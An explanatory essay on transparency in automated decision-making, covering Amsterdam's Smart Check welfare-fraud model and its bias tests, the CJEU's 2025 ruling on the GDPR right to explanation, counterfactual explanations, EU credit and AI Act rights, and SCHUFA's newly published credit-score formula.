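Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. Caseworkers were screening applications by hand and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

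According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city complied immediately when the newsroom asked for documents and code in January 2023. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates each feature's contribution to the score and adds them up, so people can see which data produced the result. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

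Amsterdam consulted its data-protection officer, a personal-data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which all approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. Its members objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The developers removed age and other features, but in March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the experiment, writing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

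The project's manager attributed the opposition to emotion and fear of another scandal. This hardly addresses the objection about proportionality, which would apply even to an unbiased model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients that used Smart Check as its example. A hypothetical right of appeal raised the recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI in welfare decisions.

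### The bias tests and the pilot

The city first ran the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the ones it flagged. It measured fairness by the share of each group that the model flagged wrongly, which was 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7 per cent for Dutch citizens. The share was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one. As with COMPAS, another measure gave the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, 40 per cent of Dutch citizens and 33 per cent of others were flagged wrongly.

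To correct the bias, the developers gave faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality less weight in training and sound ones more. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened another that the city had not examined, between full-time parents and everyone else.

In mid-2023, the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

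| Screening | Sex with more wrong flags | Nationality with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model, before the pilot | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men, as before | Almost no difference |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. It adds that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly.

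The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A higher threshold would have helped. The reversed bias is harder to explain, even though the model was simple enough to read. It may have arisen because the applicants in those few months differed from earlier ones.

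These figures exist because Amsterdam gave the journalists counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic characteristics, before and after the correction. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the arrangement produced the error rates that were missing in Rotterdam.

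In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. A promised report on human bias in the welfare process was still overdue in 2025.

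### Would people game a published model?

Public bodies often refuse this kind of disclosure because they fear people will learn how to avoid detection. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants and contractors, who worked on machine learning for governments in five countries. The head of analytics at one tax agency was willing to say which sectors its fraud models covered but feared the models would become less useful if their weights were public. A police contractor described gangs that might send nine people through an application process to find the loophole for a tenth.

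Some of the people Veale interviewed also worried about their own staff. Another tax agency did not show auditors individual risk profiles, in case the profiles steered their investigations. Most of these fears were hypothetical, and few interviewees had seen anyone game a machine-learning system in use. Prison services in Britain and the Netherlands already published the weights of their models for predicting reoffending.

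The usual reply to the argument for secrecy is that people cannot change many of the model's features. The Pulitzer Center points out that Rotterdam's model judged people on characteristics they could not control. Being older lowered a person's risk score, for example, but people cannot change their age. They can change other features only in ways the city would welcome, such as by passing a Dutch exam. Features that stand in for ethnicity should not be in the model, and keeping them secret mainly protects them from criticism. Rotterdam later decided that its language features were unacceptable.

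This reply doesn't cover every case. A recipient who learned that living with other people raised the score might hide a flatmate whom they are required to report. The objection is strongest for features based on recipients' own statements and weakest for those the city can check in its records.

The two cities offer little evidence about what happens when a model is public while in use. Rotterdam released its model only after retiring it, and would not share details of the planned successor. Amsterdam's Smart Check ran for only a few months. An agency worried that people would game a public model could still let auditors or journalists examine a live one under conditions, as Amsterdam did with its data.

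### Journalists and councils as audiences

Journalists had the time and skill, which most residents lack, to use the code and the model. Their work gave the public a detailed account of what had gone wrong, but neither city stopped its model because of it. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, almost two years before the story appeared, after criticism from its audit office and after internal tests found bias. Some accounts nevertheless credit Lighthouse Reports with ending it. Amsterdam stopped its model because of its own pilot results, a year and a half before the journalists published their findings.

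City councils have the power to stop a model and need information about it before officials start using it. Amsterdam's council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development and in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The council got a technical session on how the model worked in March 2024, four months after Groot Wassink had stopped it, and members endorsed his decision in April. IJmker's main questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified, were political, and better bias figures would not have settled them.

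### What the residents received

Welfare recipients in Rotterdam were invited to a re-examination. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that recipients could not get a clear view of the algorithm's part in this. According to the Pulitzer Center, the auditors also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Americans who are refused a credit card are entitled to more information than this.

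Rotterdam planned to be more transparent with a successor model. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) states that the privacy statement for welfare recipients did not mention risk scoring. Anyone who asked could learn whether the algorithm had selected them, their score, and the features used with their relative importance. But a feature's importance across all recipients does not explain one person's score. The city wanted to use interpretable ("glass box") models to explain individual scores. The official re-examining a recipient would not know how the city had selected that person. This protects recipients from an official who already suspects them, but it also means that the official cannot tell them why they were selected.

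Amsterdam's applicants could read about Smart Check in *Researchworthiness*, a public entry in the national Algorithm Register. The entry gives the model's purpose and the kinds of data it used, and states that staff would check every flag before any decision. It mentions training staff to use the model's information about each application, but doesn't mention giving that information to the applicant. It contains no error rates. The entry is marked "out of use" and was last changed in September 2025, but it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot gave the city good reason to correct both statements.

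Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in 2024 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under rules from October 2025, the city's welfare advisory council has up to twelve seats, and clients or their representatives must hold at least six. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) has asked ten Dutch municipalities to publish all impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms.

*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) sets out Rotterdam's new rules, which require a human-rights assessment for high-risk algorithms and an entry in a public register. The city still had documents to write, including the guidance on how to explain an algorithm to the residents it affects.

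## A refused phone contract in Austria and the European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to information about automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this right covered a general description of the system or the reasons for an individual result. The EU's highest court ruled on this in 2025, in a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

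### The refusal

An Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already sent her.

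D&B had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to decide exactly what information D&B was required to give her.

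An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought D&B should give CK her personal data as it had used them, the formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. In the loan example, this would mean giving the applicant the formula, her file and enough other results to confirm that the formula was the one actually used.

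The court had reason to want such a check in this case because the score that D&B had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Even a complete explanation of the score she was shown would not have explained the refusal.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in February 2022. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU's judgment of February 27, 2025, interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which is part of the right of access that lets people find out what an organisation does with their data. When a system makes a decision without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

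The judges compared the translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful and the Romanian one relevant, while the English and German words can refer to the information's intelligibility or its quality. They treated these meanings as complementary. They also reasoned that a person can't properly use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her view of an automated decision and contest it without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. She must be able to understand which of her data D&B used, however complex the processing. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score she had received, D&B must explain the difference too.

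Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The 10,601 numbers of the small neural network in the loan example would clearly fail it. The original loan formula is a harder case, since it is short enough to print in a letter with a sentence about each feature. The judgment does not forbid companies to disclose a formula, but it accepts earlier official guidance that they do not always have to disclose the full algorithm. CK therefore had no automatic right to the most important item on the expert's list.

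The CJEU also suggested that telling CK how far a variation in her data would have changed the result might be transparent enough, but it left that decision to the Vienna court. This would be a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not use that term.

The judgment does not mention error rates, so CK can learn why she got her score without learning how often such scores are wrong. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let her verify D&B's account. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data under another part of the right of access, and that the explanation must describe what D&B actually did, but it gave her no direct way to verify the explanation. Metikoš's *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and introduces a burdensome procedure for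 weighing interests.

### Who weighs a trade secret

When a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance in this way. The weighing also should not end with the person getting no information at all.

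In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges in the Loomis case never saw the COMPAS formula. Under the European procedure, a regulator or judge can have an expert check the formula while the affected person receives the reasons in plain language. This suits both audiences, but the affected person has to rely on the authority to do the checking and wait for it. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in the Federal Administrative Court.

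### The earlier dispute

The dispute over whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation began before the regulation took effect in 2018. The phrase "right to obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding introductory text that helps courts interpret the law. In their 2017 article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that the binding Article 22(3) lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision, but no explanation. According to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), they found no ambiguity in the article for the recital to resolve. They read the right of access as covering a system's general functionality, and called this a "right to be informed".

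Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later in 2017, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the binding text was enough to establish the right without the recital. Information about the logic of a decision has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, usually someone without technical training, and help her exercise her rights. They also doubted that a system's functionality could be neatly separated from a specific decision, because anyone who has the inputs and knows how the model treats them can work out the result, as the applicant could with the loan formula.

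*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) described the right's existence and scope as contested, with no case law on the point. The CJEU's later reasoning is much closer to Selbst and Powles's. The court found the right in Article 15, derived its content from what a person needs to contest a decision, and cited recital 71 in support. It called this a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The ruling settles that the right exists for fully automated decisions.

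According to *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), the CJEU left open what counts as the meaningful information a company must give the person. Before the judgment, an Amsterdam appeal court had required a company to disclose only the weights its system used across all cases. An adviser to the CJEU had wanted companies to also disclose the reasons for the individual result. The judgment makes it hard to defend disclosing only the general weights, because they do not explain one person's score. But a company can choose between several ways of explaining an individual result, and its choice may lead the applicant to do very different things.

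### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Two of the sceptics from 2017 had a practical proposal. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell suggested telling people the smallest change to their data that would have produced the result they wanted. They hoped that this would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, without the company having to disclose its model. A computer can search for the change by solving

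min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the score she wants. The squared term penalizes missing that score, and d is the distance between x and x′. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to y′.

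The distance measure determines what counts as a small change. Simply adding up the changes would make the answer depend on the units, since a raise of 17.5 thousand is also a raise of 17,500. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore divide the change in each feature by a typical deviation for that feature:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| ÷ MAD(k)

MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is calculated by measuring how far each person's value for feature k lies from the median and taking the middle one of those distances. Suppose that among the invented lender's customers it is one for missed payments and five for years at the address. For income, take one lender whose customers typically deviate by 10 thousand and another whose customers typically deviate by 25 thousand. The applicant, with 585 points, needs 620:

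| Change | New score | Distance, if incomes typically deviate by 10 thousand | Distance, if incomes typically deviate by 25 thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 625 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 17.5 thousand more income | 620 | 1.75 | 0.7 |
| Seven more years at the address | 620 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The first lender would tell her about her missed payments and the second about her income, although the formula and her file are the same. The comparison group similarly changed the ranking of the reasons in American refusal letters.

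Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce short explanations. With a weighted sum like this one, the solution with the smallest total changes only the feature that yields the most points per typical deviation. Adding up the squares of the scaled changes would instead spread the change over all three features. The first lender would then advise the applicant to have an income of 32.7 thousand, 1.47 missed payments and 2.7 years at her address.

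Even with the better measure, the lender has to restrict the search to whole numbers. Otherwise the search would recommend 1.125 missed payments, which gives exactly 620. And if more than half of the customers have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for that feature is zero, and the formula can't divide by it. The lender would then need another measure of spread, and the choice of measure could again change the explanation.

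### Acting on a refusal and contesting it

The applicant may not be able to make the nearest change. She cannot go back and pay a bill on time, although an old missed payment may eventually drop out of her record. An income of 47.5 thousand would require a 58 per cent raise. Seven more years at her address would be enough, but she would be 33 by then. She might find it easier to earn 10 thousand more and stay at her address for three more years, which would also add 35 points. The first lender's search would not return this combination, because one fewer missed payment is a smaller change.

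The missed payment is the most useful of the three for contesting the refusal. If a clerk entered one missed payment twice, the applicant can use her right of access to see that the lender recorded two, and she can show from her bank statements that she missed only one. The counterfactual then shows that the correction brings her score to 625 and that the lender should have approved her.

The best grounds for a complaint may be features that nobody can change. The Vienna expert's examples of data that D&B had processed included date of birth, address and sex. If CK learned that she would have got the contract had she been a man, she could take that to a lawyer, even though it would be useless as advice. Some developers design counterfactual methods to suggest only changes that people can make, which is sensible for advice, but such a method would never produce this explanation for CK.

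### Three European rights

Since November 20, 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has given people refused credit in the EU a second right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides a third.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A decision with such effects relies on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
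| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the processing, which may be a scoring company | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
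| Related rights | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a right to contest the decision, usually under Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a review of the assessment and decision | None in the same article |

The directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment. Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that its staff made the decision, although the CJEU held in an earlier case (C-634/21) that a score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The directive also requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An explanation that mentions other information, such as the shopping habits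 in Farahany's story of Sarah, could reveal a breach.

In France, a lender that refuses an application after automated processing must tell the applicant that the processing was automated, that she has a right to human intervention, and how to contest the decision, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). Human review does not guarantee her the loan. Austria's new consumer credit law also covers "buy now, pay later" offers, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). CK would still need the GDPR, because an ordinary phone contract, which the customer pays for month by month as she uses the service, is not a credit agreement under the EU consumer credit directive.

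Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant whose prospective employer uses an AI system's ranking but makes the final choice itself. Consumer credit rules do not protect her, and the GDPR might not either if the employer actually weighed her case. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls the right essential for accountability, enforcement and redress.

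It is unclear whether that job applicant can use Article 86 yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86, one of the Act's remedies, is in a separate chapter whose general starting date was August 2, 2026, so on a literal reading the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An employer could argue that nobody can demand an explanation of a high-risk system before the law treats any system as high-risk.

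### A "regulatory fiction"?

Several papers published in 2026 question how useful these rights are in practice. One, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, finds that most of the academic literature meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so, according to the blog SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Making that connection is difficult because different laws require explanations for different purposes. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements from fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability.

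Górski objects that explanation methods help the engineers who build models but do little for customers. A bank might tell someone that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a refusal. This complies with a duty to explain, but the customer cannot do much with it, and Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". He cites experiments in which lawyers read texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced an AI system, and were unsure what to make of the highlights. He also notes that the directive does not define the "logic" a lender must explain, which could mean anything from a statement that the lender used an AI system to the full set of formulas.

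Górski thinks lenders should justify their decisions to refused borrowers the way judges justify rulings. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not an account of which neurons fired. A judge who follows an expert's opinion still has to give reasons, so a bank should not be able to rely on a credit agency's score without giving its own.

A justification would help CK more than the phrase "equal weighting". But Górski separates the reasons offered for a decision from the process that produced it, so a persuasive justification could be as untrue to the model as the letter Sarah got from her bank. The CJEU guards against this by requiring the company to describe the process "actually applied". Borrowers therefore need both a faithful explanation of what the model did and a justification for the decision. Górski is developing software in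 which a language model would write the justification, supported by logical rules because language models can invent facts. This would make convincing letters easier to produce, so someone would also have to check them against the credit model.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the most precise criticism in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a different one, from contesting, in which she believes the decision is wrong and wants it reversed. They show mathematically that common explanation methods do little to help her contest a decision, even when she has sound intuitions about how lending should work.

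A counterfactual explanation may describe an imaginary applicant who is almost identical to the real one but would have got the loan. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, the model either wrongly refused the real applicant or would wrongly accept the imaginary one, and the explanation cannot show which. Sometimes there is no error, as when the real applicant is 17 and the imaginary one is 18 and legally able to borrow.

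LIME's simple local formulas provide even weaker evidence. One of them might show that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances. If that makes no sense in lending, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among similar applicants, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. Their proofs do not cover some other methods, such as Shapley values.

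They propose three kinds of evidence that would give a person better grounds:

- **Incorrect data.** If the applicant proves that the lender's data about her were wrong, and the model approves her with the right data, the lender should reverse its decision. To find this out, she needs to see her data and try corrected values in the model.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, and other choices would have produced models that perform about as well. Suppose that 100 such models consider the applicant, and that 30 approve her and 70 refuse. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of them are wrong about her. A lender that picked one of the models at random therefore had at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong.
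- **Evidence the model did not consider.** A student whom a detection program accuses of cheating could show her drafts. A borrower could show that she missed two payments because her bank had failed to carry out her instructions.

The evidence about incorrect data is the strongest, because the lender would have to doubt its own model to reject it. Disagreement between models is weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. A 30 per cent chance of error is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it does not show that the refusal was a mistake. Most of the models in the example would have refused too.

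More hopeful papers on the legal value of explanations also appeared in 2026. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a lower bar for contesting a decision, requiring only information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke it. People often have to make such a demand before they can prove anything, and a letter about missed payments may prompt the applicant to look for proof. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their faithfulness, robustness and complexity match the Act's requirements. It notes that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an average customer. An explanation of that kind might satisfy the Act, but someone contesting a refusal needs an explanation of her own case.

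Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a view would let them submit new facts, and the right to an explanation could include trying other values in the model. The CJEU has not gone this far. Lenders could object that training many models and answering every new piece of evidence would be expensive, and that letting applicants test a model could expose it, as the loan formula showed. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable for an organisation to automate decisions if it cannot support the people who contest them. They admit to assuming that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, and they leave open who would provide the evidence when the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's.

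The easiest part of the proposal to implement, letting people enter their own data into the model, might have saved CK years in court. She would have seen at once whether the model that D&B used for the phone company produced the very good score that D&B had sent her.

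## The German credit score that people can recalculate

The ruling in CK's case entitles people to an account of how a company scored them, but not to the formula. SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's largest credit bureau, defended its method in court as a trade secret for years but has now published a formula. Since March 17, 2026, people have been able to calculate their own score by adding up the points for twelve criteria. *Schufa* (Hartmann, 2026) reports that the company holds data on about 68 million people and receives around 340,000 inquiries a day from businesses deciding whether to deal with a customer. SCHUFA also supplies lenders with other scores that people cannot recalculate.

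### A secret weighted sum

For its old scores, SCHUFA compared a person's record with those of people who had had similar records in the past, and estimated how likely the person was to pay. It sorted the data into types, which Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, lists from recent judgments:

- General data, such as date of birth, sex and the number of addresses used in business dealings.
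- Past payment defaults.
- Credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards.
- Credit use, such as the amount borrowed.
- Length of credit history.
- In some circumstances, address data.

Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the number of criteria at about 100, while Blasek (2025) gives more than 250. People who asked SCHUFA about themselves got a "base score" as a percentage and could pay to see separate scores for different industries. In an example from Blasek, the base score was 99.62 per cent, and the industry scores included 9,955 for banks and 9,988 for mail order. SCHUFA might name its general method, such as logistic regression, but would not say which items counted or how they were weighted.

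Logistic regression is based on a weighted sum, so if SCHUFA used it, the company could have printed its weights almost as easily as the invented lender could. People could not understand their scores because SCHUFA kept the method secret, not because the method was too complicated.

In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA had to disclose the data it held on a person and the resulting scores, but could keep the formula, the weights and the comparison groups secret. In 2022, SCHUFA put a simulator online that covered the main factors in seven steps, with 1,800 possible combinations of answers. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, called the tool a "milestone" and said it made the principle of scoring comprehensible for the first time. Basic Thinking (2022) described "milestone" as an exaggeration because the formula was still secret.

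### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation. The company disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights. Its second defence was that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied only to the lender, because SCHUFA supplied information and did not make the decision.

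The CJEU rejected this argument on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

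The judgment had less effect in Germany than its wording suggests. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, finds that most German civil courts kept their old position and supported it with new arguments. To claim an explanation, applicants also had to show that the score had been decisive, but the evidence was in the lender's files. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks sent refused customers to SCHUFA, which sent them back.

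### Four appeals that SCHUFA won

Four people who had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023 sued for a fuller explanation. Each letter contained the person's stored data, the base score, and a table of the scores sent to companies in the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each data type. In October 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ruled largely in their favour. According to Hubrig, the court required SCHUFA to disclose almost all of its weighting.

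On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. SCHUFA celebrated a victory, but the written reasons, which Rijo describes in detail, are less favourable to the company than the outcome.

They reject SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal an algorithm protected as a business secret. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The letters from 2023 already contained the ratings, so they mainly lacked the weighing.

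The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. They named six appeal courts that had demanded too much evidence from consumers. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses a contract shortly afterwards, courts should now presume that the score was the reason.

The Dresden court must now examine, score by score, whether this happened to the four claimants. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges found too vague. The Federal Court doubted that the right to an explanation covers the base score, because SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers and no lender acts on it.

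Hubrig objects that people can demand the reasons only after they have lost the loan or the flat. The right of access was supposed to let them check beforehand what companies do with their data. Someone who wants to buy a house and suspects that her score is wrong would have to apply for a loan, be turned down and then ask for an explanation, by which time someone else may have bought the house.

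### How to add up a score

The new score avoids this problem because people can see how it works before they apply for anything. It runs from 100 to 999 and, SCHUFA explains, is the sum of the points for twelve criteria, with the points reflecting each criterion's weight. The criteria include payment defaults, recent applications for accounts and cards, the age of the oldest bank contract and credit card, and the time at the current address. According to Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, a person with no active payment defaults gets 264 points for that criterion, more than a quarter of the maximum score.

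One criterion counts a person's inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards over the past twelve months. SCHUFA gives 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and zero for three or more. Several within 28 days count as one, so that comparing offers does not lower the score further.

Suppose a woman applied for a credit card on February 3 and for another on February 20, and opened a current account on June 10. The two card applications count as one, so she has two entries and gets 44 points. If her other eleven criteria add up to 590 points, her score is 634. She can also work out what will happen next:

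| What she does | Points for this criterion | Score, if the other criteria do not change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as of October | 44 | 634 |
| Applies for another card in October | 0 | 590 |
| Waits until late February, when the card applications are over a year old | 82 | 672 |
| Waits until mid-June, when the new account is over a year old too | 117 | 707 |

In reality, some of the other criteria would change, since her contracts and address also get older. She would look up those criteria in the same way.

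An American refusal letter might have given her "too many recent applications" as a reason. She learns from the points that the first entry lowered her score by 35 points and the second by 38, and that a third would lower it by 44 and a fourth by nothing. She also knows when she will get the points back. If one of the entries is a mistake, she knows exactly how many points she would regain by having it corrected. The invented lender's applicant could not have worked that out from the words "missed payments".

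The points also limit the company's control over the explanation because, unlike the reasons in an American refusal letter, they do not depend on a baseline that the company chooses. To find her biggest weakness, the woman still has to compare herself with someone, but she can choose whom. Because the points are the calculation itself, she does not have to check whether a separate explanation is faithful to it. Publishing this interpretable model provides technical transparency and also gives her causal transparency about her own score.

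### What the points leave unexplained

Consumer advice centres received many questions and complaints about the score in its first months. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases from March to May 2026. The advisers recorded cases that seemed especially striking, so the report cannot show how common the problems are.

Some people's ratings had dropped from very good to acceptable when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. SCHUFA had said that old and new scores are not directly comparable, and people cannot use the table of new points to work out why their score changed, because the old score's weights are still secret. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695, which does not take income or savings into account.

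Others understood the criteria but thought them unreasonable. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one man asked. People who switched banks or phone companies to save money objected to losing points for it. The points show how much a criterion counts but not why it should. SCHUFA writes that people who apply for many accounts and cards statistically default more often, but it doesn't say how much more often.

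Young people had a similar complaint. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not among the criteria, Biallo (2026) reports, whereas date of birth and sex were among the data types behind the old scores. But a 22-year-old, who cannot have had a credit card for 15 years, told the advice centre in Saxony that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. The invented lender's points for years at an address created the same problem. A consumer adviser quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* considers the complaint only partly justified. Settling it would require functional transparency, which a points table does not provide. SCHUFA would have to publish how many people in each age group repay their debts despite a low score.

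Even a mistake that people can find using the table may be hard to correct. One man found that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his current address. The company would change it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and he did not find out where the wrong date had come from.

The report is also relevant to whether people game a published model. Some of those who complained felt forced to put off changing banks or signing contracts to protect their points. Lenders have little reason to mind this at first. Over time, though, card applications could become a better predictor of default if cautious people learn to avoid them and desperate people do not. If everyone learns to avoid them, the criterion will become useless. SCHUFA could find out which is happening by comparing default rates from before and after it published the points.

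### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, whose group had tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, made the general case for models like this one in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that organisations should build models that people can follow instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones.

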